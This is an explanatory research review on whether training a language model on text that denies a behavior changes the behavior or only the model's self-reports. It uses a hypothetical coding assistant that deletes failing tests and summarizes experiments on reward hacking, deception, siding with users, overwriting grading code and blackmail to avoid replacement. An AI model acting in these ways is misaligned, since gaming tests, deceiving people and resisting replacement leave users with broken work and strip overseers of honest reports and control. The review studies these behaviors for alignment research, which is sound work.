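# Testing whether text that denies a behavior changes what a language model does or only what it says

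## What a model knows, what it says and what it does

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, in a stage called pretraining. At each token, the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The pretraining text includes many pieces about AI systems, such as news stories, safety research and science fiction. Some describe AI systems that misbehave, and others deny that they do. AI companies now also generate accounts of well-behaved AI, in the hope that a model trained on them will behave well too. Experiments are needed to find out whether denials have that effect. A model trained on a denial could learn to avoid the behavior, learn only to speak as though it avoids it, or pick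 up the behavior because the text mentioned it.

Finetuning continues the same process on a smaller, selected body of text. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes that text as news articles, textbook passages, scripts and commentary that all treat one claim as true. The experiments in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) made a single pass over 10,000 such documents for each fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that the method often, but not always, implants what they count as genuine belief. Post-training later turns a text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations and feedback on its answers. For example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their models in *Alignment Pretraining* on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

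### Orrin and the failing test

Suppose a company builds a coding assistant called Orrin, and a programmer asks it to repair a function. The project includes tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the right results, and one of them fails. Orrin can fix the function, or it can delete the failing test so that all the remaining tests pass while the function stays broken. Deleting the test would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The affirmed claim here is "Orrin deletes failing tests". The company finetunes Orrin on several thousand documents that deny this claim, including blog posts, manual pages and an interview with an engineer who has never seen Orrin delete a failing test.

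This training could change the probability the model assigns to the affirmative claim "Orrin deletes failing tests." A language model assigns a probability to any string of words by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Researchers can therefore compute how probable "deletes failing tests" is after "Orrin" without asking the model any questions. That probability could rise because the denying documents put "Orrin" next to "failing tests" thousands of times, even if Orrin's answers and its behavior in a code repository stay the same.

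Reported belief is what the model says is true when asked, whether directly ("Do you delete failing tests?") or indirectly ("A test vanished after Orrin's last change; what probably happened?"). Before the training, Orrin might have answered "occasionally, under time pressure", and afterwards "never". It could give the new answer and still delete tests as often as before.

Capability is whether the model can do something when asked. Deleting a file is trivial for a current coding assistant, but there are subtler versions, such as changing a configuration line so that the test runner silently skips one test. A document that explains which line Orrin never touches also provides the information needed to make that change. A weaker Orrin could learn from the document how to do this on request without becoming more inclined to do it unasked.

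Propensity is how often the model does the behavior in a stated set of situations where it can and nobody tells it to. If Orrin deleted tests in ten of every hundred suitable repositories before the training and in two afterwards, its propensity fell, even if it still says it deletes tests "occasionally" and can still delete any file on command.

Capability and propensity are easy to confuse because an experimenter sees only what the model did. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviors and separates them from capabilities by how they affect success. More capability never lowers the chance of success, which the standard model from educational testing gives as $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the ability, $b$ the difficulty, $a$ the sharpness of the transition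 and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so the paper multiplies two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, and success is likely only between the limits. For example, a programmer who asks Orrin for a clean-up wants obsolete tests deleted. If training had stopped Orrin from ever deleting tests, it would fail this task, and the failure would look like incompetence. Conversely, if Orrin were too weak to find the test folder, it would delete nothing and could appear to have no propensity to delete tests. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn that existing evaluations conflate capability and propensity when situations vary in difficulty, which is why the definition of propensity above includes the condition that the model can do the thing.

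### Acting on facts that the prompt leaves out

A denial in training text can change a model's propensity only if it influences what the model does later, such as when the model is working in a repository months afterwards with no blog post about Orrin in its prompt. Researchers call this use of facts learned in training but absent from the prompt out-of-context reasoning. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated it with seven fictitious chatbots. The researchers finetuned models on descriptions such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", with no sample of Pangolin talking. When they then asked the model a question in English under the name Pangolin, it could answer in German. Accuracy was about zero when the descriptions repeated the same wording, but the effect appeared once the researchers paraphrased each description, in up to 300 different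 ways. A failed attempt with a handful of identical denials would therefore be weak evidence about denials in general.

Training a model to behave a certain way can also change how it describes itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which models finetuned to pick the risky option in a series of choices could sometimes report that they were risky, even though their training text never described them that way.

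In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) trained a small chat model on examples of refusing to give medical advice, along with statements that questions about certain body parts should be answered. For those body parts, the statements multiplied the odds of answering rather than refusing by about 1.8 (an increase of 0.58 in the natural logarithm of the odds). That would raise a 1% chance of answering to a little under 2%. The effect was systematic but, as Meinke and Evans note, too weak to matter much in practice, and the examples of refusal affected the model far more than the statements did. The models date from 2023, and the statements were isolated sentences, whereas later work uses long and varied documents. The result is therefore better evidence that statements can change a model's behavior than of how large the effect is today.

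### Three kinds of denying text

"Orrin never deletes failing tests" describes the model being trained. A company could also finetune Orrin on text about other systems, such as a history of coding assistants that left failing tests alone, or on a prohibition, such as "Coding assistants should not delete failing tests." A human reader would take all three as discouraging the deletion of failing tests, but they assert different things, and a model could learn something different from each.

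Descriptions of other systems have produced some of the largest shifts so far. Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch on data that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The share of misaligned choices on questions matching those documents fell from 45% to 9% when the AI in the documents acted well, and rose to 51% when it acted badly. The documents showing good behavior also mentioned the misbehavior, because they included the AI's reasons for avoiding it. But the questions offered two written courses of action, so they measured how the model predicts an AI assistant would act rather than what the model itself does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring behavior. Its test puts Anthropic's model Claude in charge of tasks in a fictional company, where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid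 being replaced. Training on documents about the written constitution that sets out Claude's intended character, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Those training documents mixed all three kinds of text, so the result can't show which kind caused the drop.

Unlike other denials, a prohibition is consistent with the behavior still happening. A reader may infer from "assistants should not delete failing tests" that some assistants do, so Orrin could come to report a higher rate of deletion while deleting tests less often. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how an AI should behave and why. On a test of harmful self-preservation, combining these documents with example conversations reduced misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents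 nor the conversations alone reduced them nearly as much. This suggests that a rule in a document may affect Orrin mostly by shaping what it learns from later examples, and that an experimenter who tests the rule on its own could underestimate its effect.

### Claims about the model itself

Finetuning a model on documents that give Mount Everest's height as 5,000 meters does not change the mountain's height. The claim "Orrin never deletes failing tests" is different when Orrin is the model being trained, because its truth depends on Orrin's conduct, which the training can change. If the claim is false when written, training on it could make it true, or Orrin could learn to repeat it while it stays false. Orrin would then be wrong about itself but not necessarily lying, because nothing in pretraining checks a model's statements about itself against what it does. As Berglund and colleagues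 point out, the pretraining objective is to predict the next word in human documents. The accuracy of such self-descriptions has to be measured separately.

Another difficulty is that the model has to connect the name to itself. Berglund and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He doesn't act on this fact because he does not know that he is Brad Pitt. A model could similarly learn a great deal about Orrin's habits and never apply any of it. Kutasov and colleagues found signs of a partial connection in Claude. After training on the constitution documents, the model gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap persisted even in the production model Claude Opus 4.5.

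A model that has made the connection doesn't adopt everything it reads about its namesake, either. The research note *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes finetuning Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents of the form "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". The finetuned model behaved as though X were true to a moderate extent when the false belief was harmless, and much less when acting on it would have hurt the user. Deleting tests hurts the user, so Orrin might likewise resist text saying that it deletes tests more than text saying that it doesn't, although one note on one model is weak evidence for this.

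### Three rival predictions

One prediction is that the denial teaches the model to avoid the behavior. This prediction is based on out-of-context learning. On this view, an assistant's output is a prediction of what a certain character would write next, and the documents change the output by changing what that character is like. Pangolin's German is the simplest case, and the results of Tice and colleagues are what we would expect at scale if this view is right.

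Another possibility is that mentioning the behavior teaches it. "Orrin never deletes failing tests" shares every word but one with the affirmed claim, and next-token training strengthens the links among all of them. A model can also learn from the denial that an assistant might delete tests, since people seldom deny what nobody suspects. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report a small result that fits this view. Documents denying reward hacking reduced it in most of their models but slightly increased the amount of reasoning about reward. A result from Tice and colleagues is hard to reconcile with any simple account of exposure. After post-training, their model with extra documents about misbehaving AIs chose misaligned actions less often than the model without them. They suggest that early exposure to a bad behavior may make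 it easier for later training to remove.

The remaining prediction is that the text changes only what a model says about its behavior. On this view, documents mostly supply knowledge that a model draws on when someone asks a question, while its habits in a code repository come from the many examples and rewards of post-training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may recite its constitution without acting on it, though in their own experiments recall of the text and good conduct rose together. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models spoke favorably of reward hacking but still became broadly misaligned once they learned to do it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports mixed results for models' beliefs about themselves. Models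 trained to believe that they were worthless became less likely to state a need of their own than models trained to believe the opposite, by up to 15 percentage points, but the belief that they were unlovable had no clear effect on behavior.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) inferred a single number, a degree of belief, from each model's probability judgments and used it to predict the same model's decisions. The predictions were accurate for the most capable models and much less accurate for weaker ones. But the beliefs concerned whether a patient has kidney disease, who the werewolf is in a party game, and how a social science experiment turned out. A belief about a patient can be a reason to order a medical test, whereas the belief "I never delete failing tests" gives Orrin no comparable reason to leave a test alone unless Orrin tends to act in line with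 its own description, which is the point in dispute.

The table sorts the possible results of training Orrin on denials. "Reported belief" means belief in the affirmed claim, so it falls when Orrin becomes more likely to say that it never deletes tests. The middle column is for conduct that does not change, which is part of the report-only prediction.

| | Propensity down | Propensity unchanged | Propensity up |
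|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported belief down** | The denial teaches avoidance | Only the report moves, as the text intends | The mention teaches the behavior while the report follows the denial; Orrin is wrong about itself |
| **Reported belief up** | None of the three; possible if Orrin takes a prohibition as news that assistants do this, and obeys it | Only the report moves, against the text | The mention teaches the behavior, and the denial is lost |

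The top left cell is less decisive than it looks, since the work on risky choices shows that a model's report can follow a change in its behavior as well as precede it. A result of "unchanged" is also easy to get when the behavior is rare. Suppose Orrin deleted a test in one repository out of a thousand before training, and training left that rate the same. An experimenter who watches it in 300 repositories would have about a three in four chance of seeing no deletions, and would also see none if the denials had stopped the deletions entirely.

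## Building matched affirming and denying corpora

Suppose the company finetunes Orrin on its denials and Orrin then deletes fewer tests. The denials may have caused the change, but so might training on several thousand short, machine-written pieces about software testing, whatever they asserted. To isolate the effect of the assertion, an experimenter trains a second copy of the same model on a corpus (a body of training text) that affirms the claim but resembles the denying corpus in every other respect. Anything the two corpora share affects both copies, so a difference between the copies should come from whether the corpus affirms or denies the claim.

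Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, explain why training on a single claim leaves too many explanations open. They wanted to know whether models try to please the grader, the system that scores their answers. Suppose documents teach a model that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and the model starts writing more of them. It may be trying to please the grader. It may also have inferred that users like comprehensions too, or the documents may only have made comprehensions more salient. So the researchers trained two copies on exact inverses. In one corpus the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and another authority $D$, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. The other corpus swaps the two preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the copies produce $f$:

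$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Both corpora name both parties and both kinds of loop, so the effect of merely mentioning them should largely cancel when one copy's rate is subtracted from the other's. But a 20-point gap could mean that one copy moved by 20 points or that each moved by 10 in opposite directions. To measure the effect of denial by itself, an experimenter also needs the rate of a model trained on neither corpus.

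### What to hold equal

Both corpora should use the words for the behavior equally often and near similar words, because next-token training links words that appear near each other. Meinke and Evans addressed this problem in a task where models wrote profiles of schoolteachers from various countries. They trained the models on statements that nearly all teachers in a given country are women, or that nearly all are men. A model might then produce "Female" for Italy simply because it had seen that word near "Italy", so they used wordings such as "female" and "not male" about equally often. As a further check, they replaced "male" and "female" with "men" and "women", so that the words they measured never appeared beside the country. In the largest GPT-3 model, the statements multiplied the odds of the stated gender by about 1.7 before the replacement and about 1.4 after it, so word matching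 could explain some of the effect but not most of it.

The two corpora should also match in document types and number of tokens. If the document types differ, the comparison becomes partly one of textbooks against blog posts. Tice and colleagues came close to matching both. For each test question, they generated on average 2,780 documents in which an AI takes the misaligned action and 2,815 in which it takes the aligned one. Both sets drew on the same range of forms, from research papers to film plots, and each corpus supplied about 5.5 billion training tokens.

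Using the same pipeline to generate both corpora doesn't guarantee this kind of balance. Jose and Stastny used one pipeline for two corpora about reward hacking, which they did not intend as a matched pair, and the average document was about 3,600 tokens in one and about 3,100 in the other. Filtering can also make matched corpora unequal if it removes more denials than affirmations. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes discarding documents that are incoherent or off topic. Such a filter might reject more denials because an article about something that never happens can seem to have no subject.

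The two corpora should also match in their number of different phrasings, which is easier to overlook. Meinke and Evans had GPT-4 write 200 phrasings of each description in their medical task, for both "answer" and "refuse". Variety can differ even when the number of samples is equal, as it did in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026). They trained models to predict whether the next sentence of a text would contain a negation, using equal numbers of samples for negating prefixes and suffixes ("unable"), single words ("not") and longer phrases ("no longer"). Average sentence length was also similar, at 22 to 23 words. Training on prefixes and suffixes helped most. It raised the score of BERT-large, an older language model, from 46.8% to 50.1% on a test of questions about negated text, compared with 48.3% for single words. But the prefix and suffix group had 167 different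 negating expressions, against 36 single words and 11 phrases, so its advantage may come partly from variety. Although the experiment concerns understanding negation rather than behavior, it suggests that a corpus built entirely on "never" would mostly test the effect of that word rather than of denial in general, and that the company should also write that Orrin "leaves no test missing" or "is unwilling to delete" one.

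Neither corpus should show the behavior being carried out. An affirming document that prints the command Orrin uses to delete a test gives the model an example to imitate, and a denying document has no equivalent. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a manual inspection of 300 questions and answers about each fictitious chatbot to make sure that none contained an example of the chatbot's behavior.

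The two corpora may differ only in the assertion and the few words that express it. The closest match keeps the affirming documents unchanged and adds notices that they are false, as *Research note on negated reward hacking* describes. Corpora written separately to affirm and deny a claim read more naturally, but they can also differ in ways that nobody planned.

### Anthropic's two corpora on reward hacking

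The fullest example of the separate method is work by Hu and colleagues at Anthropic from early 2025. They ask readers to treat it as preliminary results shared at a lab meeting, and its models are now several generations old. They used a series of internal pretrained models, labelled by size up to XL, and a separate base model from Anthropic's small Haiku line. A base model has not yet been through post-training.

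Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the documents in three stages, following a pipeline from earlier research. Each document had to contain one fact from a list and fit a fictional description of the world. Jose and Stastny describe a later pipeline of this kind. A model writes a description of the fictional world, and the pipeline extracts key facts from it. For each fact, a model lists suitable types of document, such as a press report, a lecture or a chapter of a manual, and then lists ideas for documents of each type. The pipeline filters both lists for diversity, and another model writes the documents.

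Hu and colleagues built their denying corpus on four facts and paired each with an opposite in the affirming corpus.

| Subject of the fact | Denying corpus | Affirming corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's main aim | Fulfilling the user's intent | Maximizing its reward |
| Claude's conduct | "will NEVER reward hack" | "will ALWAYS reward hack when given the chance" |
| Anthropic's training environments | Fully secure against reward hacking | Open to reward hacking |
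| Most efficient route to reward | Following the user's intent | Reward hacking |

The affirming corpus also had three facts with no counterpart in the denying corpus, which strengthened the link between pursuing reward and hacking. One was that a model focused on reward will naturally converge on hacking. These additions made the affirming corpus larger, at 149.9 million tokens compared with 92.3 million for the denying corpus. The researchers trained on each corpus for three passes.

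In one of two checks on the match, they compared word frequencies in each corpus with those in Wikipedia, leaving out very common words. Terms about AI and reward hacking were more frequent than in Wikipedia by similar amounts in both corpora. This is good evidence that the topics matched, but it can't show whether "Claude" and "reward hacking" appeared in the same sentence equally often in both.

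For the other check, which concerned corpus size, Hu and colleagues tested the models at intermediate points in training. Behavior had already shifted after 16 steps of about 0.9 million tokens each, and most of the change came within 64 steps, or about 59 million tokens. That is less than one pass through even the smaller corpus, so the two copies had trained on the same amount of text by then, and the larger corpus's extra volume probably mattered little. But if the documents came in random order, the affirming copy had trained on all seven facts from the start, and stopping at step 64 would not remove the three that had no opposite.

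### How much the documents changed hacking

The main test consisted of office-like tasks that gave the model an incentive to cut corners. One asked for a glowing technical review of a phone, and exaggerating features or playing down reported faults counted as hacking. A language model judged the answers against a criterion written for each task. Some criteria were so vague that an innocent answer could meet them, which probably explains part of the baseline hacking rate. The models could reason in a scratchpad that, according to their instructions, no overseer would see. The prompt began with sample answers that contained no hacking or talk of reward.

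| | Neither corpus | After affirming corpus | After denying corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reasoning about how to get reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about how to get reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The affirming documents increased hacking in both models, and the denying documents reduced it by a smaller amount. Percentage points exaggerate this difference because a rate of 4.7% has little room to fall, so odds give a fairer comparison. The affirming documents multiplied the odds of hacking by about 2.0 in XL and 1.8 in Haiku, while the denying documents multiplied them by about 0.7 in both. An equally strong effect from the denying documents would have cut the odds roughly in half. However, the affirming documents also had three extra facts, so this result doesn't establish that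 affirmations are stronger than denials in general.

Two of the models did not fit the pattern. The denying documents did not reduce hacking in S, and the affirming documents did not increase it in L. Hu and colleagues have no explanation for the L result, but they attribute the S result to weak capability, because 10 to 15% of that model's answers were unrelated to the request or strayed from it, both before and after the training.

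The error bars also need careful reading because they are 68% intervals, about one standard error on each side, which makes them about half as wide as the 95% intervals many papers print. When two equally long 68% bars just touch, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. The researchers estimated the bars by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeatedly from the results already collected. If they drew from the models' answers, the bars leave out variation between training runs. The similar fall in Haiku is better evidence for the fall from 4.7% to 3.5% than anything in the XL figures alone.

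The researchers then gave the Haiku models a minimal form of post-training, which they call formatting RL, to get usable answers without otherwise changing the models. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Here, the researchers rewarded only the correct answer format. The results on the office tasks persisted after this training. The affirming documents also increased deception, while the denying documents had no effect on it. On political questions asked after the user had described their own views, the affirming documents made the model more likely to side with the user and the denying documents made it less likely.

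One of their tests closely resembles Orrin's situation. The model had to solve small Python problems and could see the code that would grade its solution, including comments explaining that a submission could overwrite the test function. The model trained on affirming documents tried to overwrite the function in 0.09% of cases, the baseline model in 0.02% and the model trained on denying documents in 0.01%. Only the affirming model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. The denying model made one fewer attempt per 10,000 cases than the baseline, which is too small a difference to conclude much about denial.

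### What survived post-training

A company would not release a model after formatting RL alone, so Hu and colleagues also put the Haiku models through more realistic training. They used supervised learning, in which the model imitates example conversations between a human and an assistant, and several variants of reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers.

| Later training | Affirming documents | Denying documents |
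|---|---|---|
| Formatting RL | Hacking, siding with the user, deception and test overwriting all up | Hacking and siding with the user down |
| Supervised learning | Hacking slightly up, possibly by chance | No effect on hacking |
| RL for helpful, honest and harmless answers | Hacking slightly up, possibly by chance | Hacking still down |

The worst effects of the affirming documents mostly disappeared. Test overwriting fell to zero or was indistinguishable from zero under every realistic training scheme. The extra deception disappeared except in one variant of reinforcement learning, where the rate was 1.5% compared with 0.1%. Under most schemes, one corpus or the other still had some effect on how often the model sided with the user, but with no clear pattern.

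The denial's effect outlasted reinforcement learning but not supervised learning. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because supervised learning trains the model on outside text, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers, which the documents have already influenced. They add that a real pipeline would apply both in sequence, which would probably weaken the effects further. If Orrin's company trains it on denials and then on a large set of example conversations, this experiment gives little reason to expect the denials to have much effect on hacking by the end.

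In another experiment, models showed almost no reasoning about reward after supervised learning for helpfulness alone. The researchers then trained them in a setting that rewarded hacking. All of them hacked more, but those trained earlier on the affirming documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others. So documents can influence later learning even when ordinary testing doesn't detect their effects.

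### Less hacking, more reasoning about reward

In XL, the denying documents cut hacking from 4.7% to 3.5% but raised reasoning about reward from 0.5% to 2.2%. Someone who read only the scratchpads might conclude that the denials had backfired. Hu and colleagues inspected transcripts and judged the increase in XL to be real. A similar increase in S came from false positives, where the model was recalling facts from the documents instead of reasoning about the task.

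The fourth fact explains them. Some denying documents discuss maximizing reward in order to argue that following the user's intent is the best way to do it. A model can learn from these documents both that reward is worth thinking about and that honest work earns the most reward. It would then reason about reward more and hack less. In Orrin's case, the company's documents might say that fixing the function always earns the highest score. Orrin could then leave the tests alone for the sake of the score, but that reason would no longer hold in a repository where deleting a test scores higher.

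This explanation fits the results, but Hu and colleagues did not test it by removing the fourth fact and training again. Training on so many pages about reward might also have produced the reasoning regardless of what the pages asserted. Training Haiku on the same denying documents raised its rate only from 0.1% to 0.3%, so both explanations must also account for differences between models. Results from Højmark and colleagues suggest that a belief about what earns reward has more effect on a model that already pursues reward. Their grader gap for list comprehensions was 33 points in an unmodified copy of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, and 86 points in a copy that other researchers had trained to reward hack.

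### Denying a behavior and affirming its rival

Only one of the four facts behind the denying corpus denies reward hacking by Claude. The other three affirm different claims, which for Orrin would be that Orrin puts the programmer's wishes first, that nobody can cheat the company's tests, and that fixing the function is the surest way to a high score. Each of these could reduce test deletion even if the corpus never included "Orrin never deletes failing tests". The claim about secure tests could do so without changing Orrin's inclinations, because an assistant trained to treat cheating as impossible has no reason to attempt it.

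The drop in hacking is therefore the combined effect of all four facts, and the denial may have contributed all of it, some of it or none. The denial may even have increased hacking. If the sentence "Claude will NEVER reward hack" made hacking slightly more likely by mentioning it, and the three affirmations reduced it by more, hacking would still have fallen. Comparing the two corpora doesn't isolate the denial's effect either, because the affirming corpus reverses all four facts together.

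The baseline model was not trained on any synthetic documents, which complicates comparisons with it. Hu and colleagues noticed that this training made their models less capable, and that models without it wrote correct Python functions more often. A somewhat less capable model might also hack at a different rate. This could affect the fall from 4.7% to 3.5%, but it largely doesn't affect the gap between 9.1% and 3.5%, because both of those models had the training. A third corpus on a neutral subject would show how much of the fall the training produces by itself.

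These distinctions matter for the advice people draw from the result. The forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private* lists the drop among its reasons for calm about public discussion of dangerous AI behavior. If public writing about a threat includes assertions that language models do not carry it out, the post argues, more such writing might be good for safety. In a footnote, the author asks whether the denying documents also said that Claude *should not* reward hack, but couldn't check because the data folder was not publicly accessible on 31 January. The published facts show that the corpus contained much more than assertions that models don't misbehave, so a writer who wanted to copy the result would have to describe what the model does instead, and why.

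The results of Tice and colleagues give some indirect support to the idea that the rival matters. They found the opposite imbalance from Hu and colleagues, with documents about well-behaved AI shifting the models' choices far more than documents about misbehaving AI. The documents about well-behaved AI combine a denial with a fully described rival, because they show the AI rejecting the bad option and then describe in detail what it does instead. But Tice and colleagues also trained and tested their models differently from Hu and colleagues, which could account for the contrast.

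### A corpus of pure denial for Orrin

To test the denial against the rival explanation, the company could write four corpora from the same templates. A typical sentence might begin "An audit of 4,000 repositories in March found that Orrin had" and continue in one of these ways.

| Corpus | How the sentence continues |
|---|---|
| Affirming | "deleted failing tests in most of them." |
| Pure denial | "deleted failing tests in none of them." |
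| Rival only | "repaired the faulty function in all of them." |
| Denial and rival | "deleted failing tests in none of them and repaired the faulty function in all of them." |

The affirming sentence and the purely denying sentence differ by one word. The documents around them can include details that don't indicate what Orrin does when a test fails, such as who carried out the audit, how long it took and which programming languages it covered. Hu and colleagues' corpus resembles the last row, but adds claims about motives and security.

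Suppose that Orrin deletes tests in 10% of suitable repositories before this training, and that neutral documents leave the rate at 10%. If pure denial lowers it to 6%, the denial has an effect of its own. If pure denial leaves it at 10% while the rival alone lowers it to 6%, the company can drop the denials and just describe good repairs. Pure denial might also raise the rate to 12% while denial and rival together lower it to 7%. In that case the denials would be making deletion more common and the rival would be more than offsetting the increase, so an experimenter who had tested only the combination would wrongly recommend the denials.

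Pure denial is hard to write because a language model asked for a long article on how Orrin never deletes failing tests will soon explain what Orrin does instead, since that makes the article worth reading. The instructions have to forbid this, and someone has to search the finished documents for words such as "repair" and "fix". The balancing method of Meinke and Evans does not help here. It uses "female" and "not male" equally often, which works because both phrases imply the same answer. The equivalent for Orrin would mix "never deletes the test" with "keeps the test", which would put a description of good conduct back into the denying corpus.

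Even a pure denial, such as "Orrin never deletes failing tests", doesn't specify what Orrin does when a test fails. Orrin could repair the function, report the failure or rewrite the test so that it always passes. Rewriting the test this way is also reward hacking, and the denial doesn't rule it out. An experimenter who counted only deleted tests would record a success if Orrin switched from deleting tests to rewriting them.

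## Denial inside the sentence and warnings around the document

To build the denying corpora described above, the company has to write new sentences about Orrin. It could save that work by keeping its affirming documents and attaching a warning to each one that the content is false. Here is a short affirming article with a wrapped warning in italics:

> *The following article is false. The events in it never took place.* Engineers at a payments firm reviewed Orrin's work on Monday. Orrin had deleted three failing tests overnight. "Orrin deletes failing tests when a deadline is close," their manager said. *Nothing in the article above is true.*

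An in-sentence denial changes the article itself:

> Engineers at a payments firm reviewed Orrin's work on Monday. Orrin had deleted none of the failing tests overnight. "Orrin never deletes failing tests, even when a deadline is close," their manager said.

### What the model learns to predict

A person would conclude from either version that Orrin leaves failing tests alone. But the two versions give next-token training different targets. In the wrapped article, the manager's "Orrin" comes directly before "deletes", so training raises

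$$p(\text{deletes} \mid \text{warning}, \ldots, \text{Orrin})$$

In the rewritten article, it raises two other probabilities:

$$p(\text{never} \mid \ldots, \text{Orrin}) \quad \text{and} \quad p(\text{deletes} \mid \ldots, \text{Orrin never})$$

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so training a model on "Orrin never deletes failing tests" makes "never" more likely after "Orrin" and leaves less probability for "deletes". The model still trains on the fragment "deletes failing tests", but not on the full sentence "Orrin deletes failing tests". An article wrapped in warnings still contains every affirming sentence in full, so a model trained on the article trains on those sentences too.

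The closing warning can do little about this, because it can't change what the model had to predict before reaching it. It mainly teaches the model that such articles tend to end with a warning.

The opening warning is more promising because it is in the model's context while the model predicts the article. The model could learn to limit the claim that Orrin deletes tests to documents that open with such a warning. But it could also learn simply that Orrin deletes tests, which predicts the article just as well. If every article about Orrin carries the warning, nothing in the training favors the first lesson over the second.

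A warning might work better if it helped the model predict the training text that follows. Orrin's company could put its warning on many stories that the model has already learned are false and leave it off true ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a precaution against this effect. Each of its training documents followed a tag containing the fact the document was about. The researchers wanted the model to believe tagged facts, so they added some documents about true facts to keep the tag from becoming a signal of falsehood.

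Some denials fall between the two forms. "The claim that Orrin deletes failing tests is false" is a single sentence, but it contains the affirmative claim word for word, and the denial comes after it. For next-token training, it resembles a very short article with a closing warning.

| Text | What the model learns to write after "Orrin" | Where the denial stands |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped warning | "deletes failing tests" | Before or after the article |
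| "The claim that Orrin deletes failing tests is false" | "deletes failing tests" | Directly after the claim |
| "Orrin never deletes failing tests" | "never deletes failing tests" | Between the name and the verb |

An in-sentence denial has its own weakness because it often depends on one short word. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models gave the same answer with and without a negation in 37 to 71% of cases. Asked what is *not* the capital of Spain, for example, a model might still answer "Madrid". When models did handle the negation, they suppressed the original answer and promoted another likely answer from the same category, such as "Paris". These experiments tested question answering rather than learning from documents, but a model that overlooks "not" in a question might also give "never" too little weight in an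 article.

### Warnings on false facts

Slocum and colleagues tested warnings placed around synthetic documents as part of their work on implanting false beliefs. They wanted to know whether a model would stop learning from the documents if it could tell they were false. The falsehoods ranged from plausible news to what they call egregious claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

In one version, every document began with a sentence calling it synthetic and "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". Another version added a summary of the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous warning, which labelled each document as a fake from "Makebelievistan", also weakened belief only in the egregious claims.

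When Slocum and colleagues asked the models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the warnings and classified the documents as false. The original model also rated many of the documents without warnings as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removing them, also made little difference. A model that can judge a document's reliability when asked therefore does not necessarily use that judgment while training on the document.

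The exception for egregious claims may exist because a model has a great deal of prior evidence about a subject like gravity, and a warning that agrees with this evidence helps it retain what it learned. The model has almost no prior evidence about whether a new coding assistant deletes tests, so "Orrin deletes failing tests" is closer to the plausible claims, for which the warnings failed.

### Telling the model to pretend

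Another intervention by Slocum and colleagues did stop the model from learning the claim. They trained the model on conversations in which the assistant gave answers consistent with the false fact. Each conversation began with an instruction that described the facts as false and told the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction and asked questions normally, the model no longer showed the false belief.

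This version used conversations instead of documents and an order to pretend instead of a warning. The researchers also tested the other combinations, so the effects of the two changes can be separated.

| | Training on documents | Training on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked as false** | Weakened belief in egregious claims only | Weakened belief in egregious claims only |
| **Marked as false, with an instruction to pretend** | Stopped egregious claims; partly weakened the others | Stopped the claims in every category |

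The conversation format alone did not prevent the model from learning the false claims. In documents, the instruction to pretend gave only partial protection. It substantially lowered belief on a test in which the model sees a true and a false account of the world side by side and picks the more likely one. Only the conversation format and the instruction together prevented learning on every test.

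Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction directs the training updates to a part of the model that handles role-play, leaving its ordinary truthful character unchanged. A simpler explanation may be enough. A chat model can already give false answers when told to pretend, so it predicts the training answers easily, leaving little to correct. Chat models have had less training in using an instruction above an article to predict what the article says. Both explanations fit the results in the table.

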